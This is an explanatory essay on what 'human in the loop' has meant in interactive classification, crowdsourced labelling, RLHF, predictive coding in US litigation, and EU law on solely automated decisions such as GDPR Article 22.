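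The simulations still assumed a perfect verifier, so Branson and colleagues also recruited 27 people to identify ten photos each. The twenty who had no experience of birdwatching or of the program took 73.7 seconds per bird and were right 54 per cent of the time. Three expert birdwatchers took 31.9 seconds and were right 93 per cent of the time. The program could show a beginner several similar sparrows, but the beginner often picked the wrong one. A user who can't identify the bird also can't reliably check the program's identification. Bainbridge saw much the same problem in asking an operator to check a computer that outperforms him.

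The computer vision in that study was only 30 per cent accurate by itself. The researchers later adjusted it and reached about 55 per cent with no user at all, roughly what the beginners had managed with the weaker version. The photos differed, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that better vision could quickly make an unskilled helper unnecessary. People could still add a good deal to a weak model. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019) gave users a similar task, and accuracy rose from 20 to 45 per cent after an average of fewer than three questions.

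The bird program doesn't fit neatly into either modern sense of the phrase. Its user isn't a labeller, because she helps at classification time "instead of during learning", as Branson and colleagues put it. Like the loan officer, she takes part in a particular decision, but she is there to make the answer more accurate rather than to act as a safeguard. There is no applicant to protect, and nobody asks her to answer for the outcome.

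One product could use people both to answer questions and to label data. *Help 'Merlin' become a wizard at identifying birds* (Ramanujan, 2013) describes a Cornell tool that would ask users about the date and place of a sighting if they had no photo. Before the launch, its developers asked the public to label photos by clicking on the birds' body parts, which taught the vision system bird anatomy.

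Razeghi and Qiu, who built similar systems for skin conditions, give another reason for involving a person. They mention public distrust of automatic solutions to critical problems, and argue that users stop doubting a result when a person has helped to reach it. Lawyers and regulators would give similar reasons. But Razeghi and Qiu's experiments measured recognition accuracy, not trust.

### CrowdFlower and routing by confidence

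CrowdFlower recruited workers online to label its customers' data. In 2015 it launched a product that combined those workers with machine-learning models trained on their labels (BetaNews, *New AI product combines human and machine intelligence*). When the company raised $10 million in June 2016, it described its product as "the essential human-in-the-loop platform for data science teams", according to SiliconANGLE.

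The model gave each item an answer and a confidence score. If the score was above a threshold chosen by the customer, the customer got the model's answer; otherwise, a person answered. VentureBeat's *CrowdFlower raises $10 million from Microsoft and others* (2016) adds that the system was supposed to improve as people fed in more labels. Uncertainty sampling uses the same scores, but here the person's answer went to the customer as well as into the training set.

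O'Reilly's *Real-World Active Learning* describes how Locu, a business-listings service, looked for multiple listings of the same business. Its software matched "Joe's Pizza" with "Joe's Pizzas" automatically, but sent the pair "Joe's Pizza" and "Joe's Italian" to CrowdFlower's workers, then retrained on their answers.

Some invented figures show what routing can do. Suppose the model is confident about 80 per cent of items and gets 98 per cent of those right. People answer the other 20 per cent and get 95 per cent of those right. Overall accuracy is then

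0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.974, or 97.4 per cent.

If the model had to answer everything, and got only 70 per cent of the hard fifth right, the result would be

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.924, or 92.4 per cent.

People remove about two-thirds of the errors by answering a fifth of the items. The model made most of the remaining errors confidently, so nobody checks them. Even if people never made a mistake, accuracy would only reach 98.4 per cent. To go higher, the customer would have to raise the threshold and pay people to check many items the model already gets right.

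In January 2016, CrowdFlower's founder, Lukas Biewald, wrote in *Human-in-the-Loop is the Future of Machine Learning* that getting a model to about 80 per cent accuracy is usually not too difficult, but that outliers and awkward cases make 98 or 99 per cent extremely hard. In his account, people solve both problems by creating the training data and handling the cases that the model can't. His example is a cash machine that reads the amount on most cheques but asks the customer to type it in when the handwriting is too loopy.

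Biewald treats the 20 per cent of cases that the model gets wrong as the cases it is unsure about. The two groups overlap only partly, and routing cases by the model's confidence works only to the extent that they overlap. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Towards Professional Level Crowd Annotation of Expert Domain Data*, call confidence thresholds unreliable for this kind of sorting. In their method, the model proposes labels for difficult images and paid workers filter out the bad ones.

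The cheque example also shows that one action can easily have two purposes. Biewald sees the customer as filling a gap in the machine's understanding, but she types the right amount to make sure that the money arrives. She is correcting a decision about her own account, which also gives the bank a free label.

Biewald's article was partly an advertisement. It recommends human labels, which he sold, and reports no experiment. His company, CrowdFlower, also described the same product, with the same threshold, differently to different audiences. In one press release, it describes the winning strategy as combining humans and machines, "not to replace humans with machines". In another, it promises models that "replace humans in some part of a business process". The releases are good evidence of how the company used the phrase "human in the loop", but they do little to show that the product worked.

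In an interview with Gradient Flow around 2017, Biewald said that customers who once asked for hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled records had begun asking for tens of millions, which he attributed to deep learning. An earlier Gradient Flow notice, *"Humans-in-the-loop" machine learning systems*, said that many data scientists had heard of human-in-the-loop systems but very few had experience of putting them into production. By July 2018 the phrase was common enough for TDWI, a business trade publication, to use it in the headline *Humans in the Loop for Machine Learning* (2018).

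### Checking the labellers

The routing example assumed that people are right 95 per cent of the time on the hardest items. Paid strangers working quickly may do much worse, so labelling companies and researchers developed ways to check their work.

The most important safeguard, according to Hays, is to mix in test questions whose answers the customer already knows, and to drop workers who get too many wrong. The test has to be long enough to distinguish careful workers from those who guess. Suppose each question has two possible answers and workers must get seven out of ten right. A worker who is right 80 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of passing, while one who guesses at random has a 17 per cent chance. If they must get 14 out of 20 right, the chances are 91 per cent and 6 per cent. Workers know that these tests exist, so the test questions have to look like the others,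 or a lazy worker can spot them and answer only those carefully.

Higher pay doesn't replace testing. Hays warns that it speeds up the work more than it improves the quality, and can attract scammers.

Another check is to give the same item to several people and take the majority answer. If three people each have an 80 per cent chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are, or exactly two:

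0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three labellers who are each 80 per cent accurate therefore reach 89.6 per cent by majority vote, and five reach 94.2 per cent. But if each is only 40 per cent accurate on a confusing pair of species, three reach 35.2 per cent, so voting makes the result worse.

Workers' mistakes often aren't independent either. Belongie describes "schools of thought" among workers asked to find ducks. Some picked only ducks, some included grebes, and others also added geese. Extra votes won't correct a mistake that most voters share. *Bugs in the Data* examines the wild animals in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photos whose creators consulted no wildlife experts. Ecologists found that over 12 per cent of the animal photos had wrong labels, and in some categories over 90 per cent did.

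Majority voting also counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, long before online labelling, avoids this. It gives each worker a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probability that she gives each answer when each label is the true one. One worker might recognise nearly every finch but call half the buntings finches as well. If t is the true label and a₁, a₂ and so on are the workers' answers, then

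P(t | a₁, a₂, …) ∝ P(t) · P₁(a₁ | t) · P₂(a₂ | t) · …

where P₁ comes from the first worker's table, P₂ from the second's, and so on. Suppose finches and buntings are equally common, and a worker who is right 95 per cent of the time says "finch", while two who are right 60 per cent of the time say "bunting". The majority answer is "bunting". Under the Dawid–Skene model, the odds on a finch are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)², or about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 89 per cent.

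Nobody knows the workers' accuracies in advance, so the method estimates them together with the labels. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, sets out the steps:

1. Give every item its majority label.
2. Treat those labels as correct and work out each worker's accuracy.
3. Treat those accuracies as correct and work out the most likely label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

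This method is attractive because it needs no answer key, but without one it can go wrong when most workers make the same mistake. Step 1 then gives the wrong label, and step 2 gives a low accuracy to the few workers who were right. Including some test questions with known answers can help to catch this. The basic model also treats every item as equally hard, an assumption that later versions drop. Vaughan reports that in a comparison of seventeen methods of this general kind, different ones did best on different data, but the 1979 original performed fairly well. In *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (2018), modelling the skill of labellers cut errors by 90 per cent compared with majority voting on data from iNaturalist, a website where people identify one another's wildlife photos.

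### Preference ratings for language models

Unlike a photo of a finch, which has a correct label, a request for a polite letter of complaint has many good answers. Developers of language models therefore often ask people to compare answers instead of labelling them, and use the comparisons to train the model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A labeller sees two or more answers to the same request and ranks them. The developers then train a separate program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts which one people will prefer:

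P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The prediction is 50 per cent if the two scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty usually stops it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise produce odd answers that score well but that people would dislike. The reward model lets a limited number of human comparisons guide training on far more answers than people could read.

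For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. A disagreement about a bird photo means that someone is wrong, but two careful people may prefer different answers because they want different things. A majority vote therefore gives the more popular answer, and a test question checks whether a worker shares the developer's taste as well as whether she is paying attention. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had learned the preferences of a particular group of people.

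These contractors are humans in the loop in the training sense. They influence how the model answers millions of later requests, but they don't see those answers and can't stop them. Developers can also collect preferences from ordinary users, including from the approvals and refusals they give AI agents.

### Language models as labellers

Language models now do some of this labelling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model use a short list of written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Many researchers use language models for the sort of text labelling they once paid CrowdFlower's workers to do.

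Whether a model can replace people depends on how good the people are. The hired workers in the study by Totakura and colleagues made so many mistakes that a model wouldn't need to be very accurate to do better. Without an answer key, it is harder to tell whether a model is more accurate than the people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a method for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one human labeller at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as the missing person did, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the labellers. In tests of six models on ten data sets, some models passed on some tasks, and the best commercial models did better than the open ones.

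Good agreement on individual labels may not be enough to ensure correct conclusions. Baumann and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social-science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About a third of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half with small models. More accurate models did better, and current models are stronger than any in the study. But even an accurate model can mislead if its errors are biased, for example if it misses sarcasm more often in one party's posts than in another's.

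Voting doesn't solve this problem for models. Three answers from the same model are less independent than answers from three separate people, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and different models may share some of them. People therefore remain useful even when a model does nearly all the labelling. They can carefully label a small random sample, and researchers can compare the model's answers with theirs before relying on the rest.

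## Trained classifiers for document review in American lawsuits

Lawyers in American civil cases label documents to train a classifier, much as the radiologist labels scans. Suppose several women sue their employer for favoring men in pay and promotion, and ask for every document on those subjects. The employer's lawyers can't read all its emails, so they read a few thousand and mark each one "relevant" or "not relevant". A classifier learns from those labels and picks out the remaining emails most likely to be relevant. Lawyers call this predictive coding or technology-assisted review.

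A federal magistrate judge in New York approved the use of trained classifiers for document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe & MSL Group* (Peck, 2012), apparently the first ruling of its kind. The lawyers were humans in the loop in the training sense, because they labelled emails to make a classifier more accurate. The judge wanted to know how many relevant documents the classifier would find and at what cost.

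### Discovery and what it costs

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. Grossman and Cormack (2011) write in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that the federal rules treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, but require courts to limit discovery when its burden outweighs its likely benefit. A lawyer must also sign the response to certify that it follows a reasonable inquiry. Each side can withhold documents protected by legal privilege, such as confidential advice to a client.

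Da Silva Moore resembled the case above. Five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of keeping women in junior jobs. MSL had about three million emails to search and estimated that reviewing and producing them would cost $5 each, or $15 million in all. Keyword searches reduced the number, but not enough. The word "training" alone appeared in 165,208 documents, which at that rate would cost more than $800,000. Costs in other cases were comparable. In a 2017 discrimination case against New York City, the plaintiffs' extra search terms would have added 90,000 records at a cost of about $248,000, according to Gilliland's *How to Make Use of Predictive Coding and Search Terms* (2018).

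Keyword searches also miss many relevant documents. In a 1985 experiment cited by Peck and by Grossman and Cormack, experienced searchers looked through 40,000 documents about a train accident near San Francisco. They believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20 per cent. Most of what they found was relevant, so they had little reason to suspect that so much was missing.

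### Predictive coding step by step

MSL's plan shows how the method worked in 2012:

1. Senior lawyers labelled a seed set, the first batch of training examples. It included a random sample of 2,399 documents, others that the lawyers chose by judgement, and the top fifty results of various keyword searches. They labelled another 4,000 documents using keywords that the plaintiffs suggested.
2. The software learned from those labels and gave every document a score from 0 to 100, with the likeliest to be relevant at the top.
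3. In each of seven further rounds, the lawyers would label at least 500 more documents and see whether the software was still turning up new kinds of relevant material.
4. Once the rankings had settled, the lawyers would choose a cut-off score. They would review the documents above it before handing them over, and discard the rest.
5. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents to check for relevant ones.

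This is close to the general active-learning cycle, except that the lawyers chose many of the examples themselves. To illustrate why it saves money, Peck says the documents that score above 50 might make up only a fifth of a collection but include 97 per cent of the relevant ones. Those below 15 might be so unlikely to be relevant that nobody needs to read them, and the lawyers can weigh the cost of reading the ones in between.

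MSL wanted to fix the cut-off in advance at the top 40,000 documents, because reviewing those would cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke". If many important documents turned out to rank below the cut-off, MSL would have to review more.

### Precision, recall and elusion

Lawyers judge the result by precision and recall, the two measures that Lewis and Gale used for news titles. The plaintiffs care most about recall, the share of relevant documents that the review finds, because a discarded document may be the one that proves their case. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because nobody knows how many relevant documents the discard pile contains. The final sample gives an estimate of elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

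Suppose a company has 100,000 documents and produces 12,000, of which 9,000 are relevant. Its precision is 9,000 / 12,000, or 75 per cent. Its lawyers then read a random 2,000 of the 88,000 discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones:

elusion = 20 / 2,000 = 1 per cent

missed documents ≈ 0.01 × 88,000 = 880

recall ≈ 9,000 / (9,000 + 880) = 91 per cent

Another random sample might easily have contained 14 relevant documents or 27. The 95 per cent confidence interval for elusion therefore runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent, which means the company missed between 540 and 1,360 documents and its recall was between 87 and 94 per cent. A sample four times as large, with 80 relevant documents, would narrow the range for recall to between 89 and 93 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes in reading the sample. If she overlooked ten relevant documents and the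 sample really contained 30, the estimate of recall would fall to 87 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. If only 1 per cent of a collection is relevant, a company that produces nothing has an elusion of 1 per cent and a recall of zero.

### Grossman and Cormack's comparison with manual review

Many lawyers thought the safest method was to have a person read everything. Maura Grossman, a litigator, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, challenged this in a 2011 article. They used data from a 2009 exercise organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams received 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company, along with a mock lawsuit and mock requests for documents. One request was for everything to do with fantasy football and gambling on football.

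The article covers two teams that handled five requests between them. H5, a San Francisco company, took one and wrote large numbers of narrow search queries instead of training a classifier. Cormack's own team at Waterloo took the other four. It began with keyword searches, labelling about 12,500 documents at 22 seconds each, and used the labels to train a program originally designed to filter spam. People then labelled about 50,000 of the documents the program scored highest, at three seconds each. The work took 118 hours in all, and a person had looked at every document the team produced.

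For comparison, law students or professional reviewers had labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack used this sample to estimate how well the same people would have done on the entire collection. The teams could appeal against any label to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

Across the five requests, the two teams averaged 76.7 per cent recall and 84.7 per cent precision, though people had read only about 1.9 per cent of the documents. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, the manual reviewers missed between 20 and 75 per cent of the relevant documents, depending on the request, and their precision was far lower. The article also describes the recall of the two methods as similar, but that can't be true of every request, because manual recall fell as low as 25 per cent while neither team's fell below 67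 per cent.

The result is good evidence that reading every document isn't the gold standard, but weaker evidence for predictive coding in general. It covers only two teams and five requests, and Cormack led one of the teams. The teams chose which labels to contest, which may have helped them, though the manual reviewers' uncontested labels counted as correct. Grossman and Cormack warned that technology-assisted reviews are not all equally good. Three years later, they complained that companies were citing their article to sell software that worked quite differently from Waterloo's.

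### Continuous active learning

Waterloo's method became known as continuous active learning. The software shows lawyers the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant, retrains on the labels they give, and then shows them the next batch. This continues until hardly any relevant documents turn up. Each label improves the ranking and also decides what happens to that document, so there is no separate training stage.

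In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman tested the method against two commercial alternatives. One trained the classifier on random documents, and the other used uncertainty sampling. In both, lawyers stopped training the classifier before reviewing the documents it ranked highest.

The test covered eight requests, four from the Enron exercise and four from real legal matters, in collections of 293,549 to 1,118,116 documents. A computer stood in for the reviewer, labelling documents in batches of 1,000 by looking up the labels people had given them earlier, including mistaken ones. Cormack and Grossman counted how many documents someone would have to read, in training and review together, to find 75 per cent of the relevant ones.

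| Request | Share of collection relevant | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling, best case | Random training, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| Fantasy football | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
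| Regulator's request A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Regulator's request B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Subpoena C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Regulator's request D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Random training did worst every time, as expected when so few documents are relevant. Uncertainty sampling did almost as well as continuous active learning only because the test stopped its training at the ideal moment, which real lawyers couldn't have known. For the commodity deals, if they had stopped training after 2,000 documents, they would have needed to read 237,000 documents instead of 7,000.

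Lewis and Gale had found the opposite in 1994, when training on titles the classifier was unsure about produced far better classifiers than training on titles it rated as likely to be relevant. The results differ because Lewis and Gale wanted a good classifier that would go on sorting news, while a lawyer wants to find the relevant documents in one collection. Each version of the lawyer's classifier only has to find the next batch before the software replaces it. Labeling borderline documents may improve the classifier, but it takes up the lawyer's time with material that matters little to the case.

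The choice of seed set can still greatly increase the amount of reading. When Cormack and Grossman started continuous active learning from 1,000 random documents instead of a keyword search, the change made little difference on seven of the requests. On the request about financial forecasts, only two of the 1,000 documents were relevant, too few to get the process going, and the number of documents reviewers needed to read rose from 6,000 to 637,000. A year later, in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) presented a version that could start with only a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document.

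The method was Cormack's own, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. The simulated reviewer also labelled a document the same way every time, whereas a real reviewer gets tired or changes her mind. Cormack and Grossman suspected that real conditions would favour their method, because reviewers would see similar documents together and learn early how to recognise relevant ones, but they left this for others to test.

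### Da Silva Moore, Rio Tinto and Hyles

After a press release from a company working for the plaintiffs, many blogs said that Peck had ordered the parties in Da Silva Moore to use predictive coding. He corrected this in the opinion. Both sides had accepted the method but disagreed about how to carry it out. He gave five reasons for allowing it: the parties' agreement, the number of documents, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost, and the openness of MSL's plan.

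Peck relied on the final sample of discarded documents and on disclosure as proof of quality. MSL would show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document that it labelled in the seed set, the seven rounds and the final sample, including the irrelevant ones. Peck set no minimum recall, but he could order more rounds if the software was still "doing weird things" after seven.

In March 2015, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A*, a dispute between two mining companies, that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to. He approved a plan that both companies had agreed to. Each company would have an expert label a random control set, which the software didn't train on, and would compare the classifier's answers with the expert's after every round of training. Rio Tinto's lawyers would stop training when they were satisfied with precision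 and recall, then check a sample of the discarded documents. If they had to change more labels than the margin of error allowed, they would resume training.

Peck added that it was wrong to hold predictive coding to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. If every use of a classifier led to a dispute over its accuracy, the legal fees could exceed the savings from using it.

When Peck decided *Rio Tinto*, courts had so far refused to make an unwilling party use the method, but he noted that in the two cases he cited, the producing parties had already spent over $1 million on other methods. He left open what a court might do if the question came up earlier. His ruling in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) left the choice of method to the party producing the documents, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.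 On that principle, a plaintiff can't insist on a classifier even if it would find more documents than the review her opponent prefers. She can still object if the documents she receives have gaps.

Judge Peck had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article before he cited it in *Da Silva Moore*. In July 2015, he appointed Grossman as special master in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* to help with disputes about the method (Peck, 2015). A small group of people both produced the evidence and applied it, though this doesn't make the evidence wrong.

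### Objections to the tests and the labels

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* complained that nobody had decided how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample before the review counted as a failure. They argued that leaving this until later was "kicking the can down the road". Judge Peck replied that the number alone wouldn't determine whether the review had failed, because one damning email might require more training, while several that repeated known facts might not matter.

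A sample of 2,399 discarded documents can show roughly how many relevant documents the review missed, but it can't show that none of them was important. If 100 damning emails were among three million discarded documents, the sample would have only about an 8 per cent chance of including any of them.

A second dispute was about whether the other side should see the seed set. If MSL's lawyers labelled emails about promotion "not relevant", the software would learn to discard more of them, and the plaintiffs would never know. In another case, against IBM, the parties checked and found that some seed documents labelled irrelevant were relevant. But disclosure means giving an opponent irrelevant documents that it otherwise has no right to see, and perhaps clues to the lawyers' thinking. Judges were split on whether to order disclosure, and one concluded that he had no authority to do so.

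Peck replied in *Rio Tinto* that the other side could check the outcome by estimating recall and examining a sample of discarded documents. He also thought the contents of the seed set mattered much less in continuous active learning, where later labels soon outnumber the ones in it. Recall estimates and samples of discards are reliable only if the people labelling the sampled documents understand the request. A lawyer who reads "promotion" too narrowly while training the software will probably do the same when she checks the discards, and the estimate of recall will be too high.

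Reviewers also disagree with one another. In a study that Peck cites, two teams of professionals each labelled the same 5,000 documents from a telephone company's merger. They gave the same label about 70 per cent of the time, but most of the documents were irrelevant, so this figure overstates how well they agreed on which ones were relevant. Grossman and Cormack calculated that the teams agreed on only 28 per cent of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant.

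Defenders of predictive coding reply that manual review suffers from the same inconsistency, on a far larger number of documents. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 test also got good results from labels with many errors, which casts doubt on the idea that only a senior lawyer can train the software. Peck cites their finding that only about 5 per cent of disagreements concern borderline documents and the rest are mistakes. If so, more careful checking should help. But in a 2025 case involving Uber, the judge said the relevance of social-media material was sometimes a "subjective question" and let the company check samples of both what the plaintiffs had withheld and what they had marked relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

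### Review by language models

A language model can review documents without a labeled seed set. Lawyers instead write instructions describing what is relevant, test them on some documents that people have already reviewed, and revise them. The model then classifies each document, giving a reason and quotations from the text.

LinkedIn used a tool of this kind, Relativity aiR, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a class action accusing it of monopolising professional networking. Search terms first reduced the collection to 204,444 documents. The model made the final decision on each document's relevance, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the estimated elusion, the error rates and the number of human reviewers. The judge refused their request on 30 June 2026, because the parties' earlier agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using such technology,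 and the plaintiffs hadn't shown a specific gap in what they received. ComplexDiscovery points out that only LinkedIn has the data needed to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs must find evidence of missing documents without it.

In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), a former judge who had joined a law firm, calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the AI was accurate enough.

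Other litigants have secured more information. A week after *Schulte*, a judge in the same district approved an agreement in *James v. Cerebras*, which eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) summarises. Each side must disclose all the instructions it gives the model and report any change within three business days. It must also check a random sample of discarded documents, large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and the parties expect elusion of no more than 3 per cent. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) calls this the first agreement its author had seen that treats generative AI as a separate kind of review.

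The 3 per cent limit is less demanding than it sounds. In the example of 100,000 documents, the company could miss 2,640 relevant ones and still meet the limit, for a recall of 77 per cent. In seven of the eight collections in Cormack and Grossman's test, fewer than 3 per cent of the documents were relevant, so a company could have met the limit by producing nothing. Recall would be a better test, and the same sample provides most of the data needed to estimate it.

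Courts have also ordered disclosure that the parties had not agreed to in advance. On 2 July 2026, a judge in the same district ordered a company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected to how little it was producing. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* contrasts this order with *Schulte*. In the 2026 case, the FTC had raised a specific doubt about the scope of the production, and the labels could show how the company had trained its classifier.

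### The words lawyers used

Peck didn't use the phrase "human in the loop" in *Da Silva Moore* or *Rio Tinto*. In *Da Silva Moore*, he told courts to examine the process and "the interaction of man and machine". In *Rio Tinto*, he listed the current terms as predictive coding, computer-assisted review and technology-assisted review, and said lawyers now preferred the last. His 2026 article and ComplexDiscovery's account of *Schulte* both discuss people checking a model's decisions, but neither uses the phrase.

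The nearest match to the phrase "human in the loop" is in the summary of Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper, which describes software that "simulates a human reviewer in the loop". Grossman was a practising lawyer, but the paper was for a computer-science conference. American courts had adopted the practice of training a classifier on people's labels, and its measures of success, but not the phrase. Their rulings also didn't concern anything like the loan officer's duty to an applicant, since the lawyers' duty in discovery is to the opposing side and the court.

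## Laws on decisions made solely by machine

In January 1978 France passed a data-protection act that limited the use of automated profiles. Under Article 2, public bodies and private companies, including banks, could not use an automated profile of a person as the "sole basis" for a decision that involved judging that person's behaviour. Courts could not use such a profile as a basis for these decisions at all, even alongside other evidence.

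The act requires the decision to have some basis besides automated processing. It doesn't mention a human decision-maker, but in practice a person had to supply that other basis. Nearly forty years passed before a scholar called the European version of this rule a right to a human in the loop.

### From the French act to the GDPR

The French act followed a scandal in 1974, when the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, named SAFARI, to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identity number. The act opens by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

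The European Union took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 data-protection directive, which member states had to write into national law. It gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or other significant effects and was "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its Article 22 contains a similar right.

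| | France, 1978 | Directive, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that judge a person's behaviour | Those with legal or significant effects that evaluate personal aspects | Those with legal or "similarly" significant effects, with or without a profile |
| Form of the rule | A prohibition | A right "not to be subject to" the decision | The same right |
| Exceptions | None in the article | Contracts; decisions authorised by law | Necessary for a contract; authorised by law; explicit consent |
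| What the person can do | Know and contest the information and reasoning | Learn the logic and, for example, put a point of view | Obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision |

The European Commission explained its reasons while the directive was still a draft, and the legal scholar Lee Bygrave quotes them in *Minding the Machine* (2001). In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It worried that powerful institutions would base decisions on a person's "data shadow", leaving the person no way to influence the result. In 1992 it added a concern about responsibility. A computer's answer looks objective, so an official may give it too much weight and stop exercising judgement. The Commission thought computers could help with decisions but that "human judgement must have its place".

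The Commission had noticed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, yet its remedy was to require a person. This makes more sense if the person's job is to listen to the applicant and take responsibility for the outcome than if it is to be more accurate than the program.

The exceptions in the directive fit that reading. A company could decide on a contract entirely by computer if it gave the applicant what he had asked for. If it refused, it had to protect his interests, for example by letting him give his point of view. An applicant who gets his loan has nothing to contest, even if the bank made a mistake in lending.

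The lawmakers did consider accuracy. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain the reasons for its articles, organisations should use sound statistical methods, correct errors and prevent discrimination. But those duties concern the program, and none of the three laws lets a bank remove the person by proving that its program makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer.

### How Article 22 works

Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing a loan. Under Article 22, the analysis goes as follows:

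1. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects? Refusing credit normally does, and the recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
2. Did the bank base it solely on automated processing? If the loan officer made a real contribution, Article 22 doesn't apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.
3. If the decision was solely automated, does an exception cover it? The bank must show that automation was necessary for entering into or performing the contract, that a law authorised it, or that the applicant explicitly consented.
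4. Has the bank provided the safeguards? Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

A bank can use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, in a solely automated decision only if it also has suitable safeguards and either the person has given explicit consent or the use serves a substantial public interest laid down in law.

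A person can therefore be involved either before or after a decision takes effect. A loan officer who takes part before a refusal takes effect may keep the decision outside Article 22. If nobody takes part, the applicant can ask for a person to review the refusal.

This gives the bank a reason to involve the loan officer just enough that the article doesn't apply. If her involvement counts, even when she gave the refusal only a minute's thought, the applicant loses the specific right to contest it. Ben Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), calls the use of people as rubber stamps "quasi-automation". He argues that laws which treat a decision as either human or automated leave a gap for decisions that are nominally human.

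### The regulators' test for meaningful involvement

The EU's national data-protection authorities addressed this problem in guidelines that they revised in February 2018. An organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", they wrote. If an employee routinely applies a computer's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities set out what they expected instead:

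- The oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".
- The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.
- The reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

The organisation should also record how much a person is involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the risks of the system.

Under this test, a loan officer who sees only a name and a recommendation and clicks "confirm" clearly isn't meaningfully involved. An officer who reads the file, asks for missing documents and can approve the loan herself is. The case is harder to judge if she has the same powers but the bank discourages her from using them, by requiring a page of reasons to disagree with the program and only one click to agree.

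The guidelines also set no minimum time per case and no share of recommendations that the reviewer should change. A target for changes would be hard to defend, because if the loan officer confirms 98 refusals out of 100, she may be rubber-stamping them, or the program may have been right 98 times. Experiments can test whether reviewers catch mistakes, but regulators usually have to judge the procedure instead.

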